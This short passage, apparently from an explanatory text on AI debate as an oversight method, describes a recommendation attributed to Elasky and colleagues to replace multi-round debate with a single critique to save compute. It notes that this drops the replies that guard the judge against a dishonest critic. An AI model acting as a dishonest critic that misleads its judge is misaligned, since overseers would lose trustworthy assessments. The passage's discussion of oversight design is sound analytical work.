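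A company might also decide it does not need the whole debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend using a single critique to save compute on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A single critique is easier to add to existing training than a debate with several rounds, because it needs only one extra model response for each answer. But it leaves out the replies that are supposed to protect the judge from a dishonest critic.
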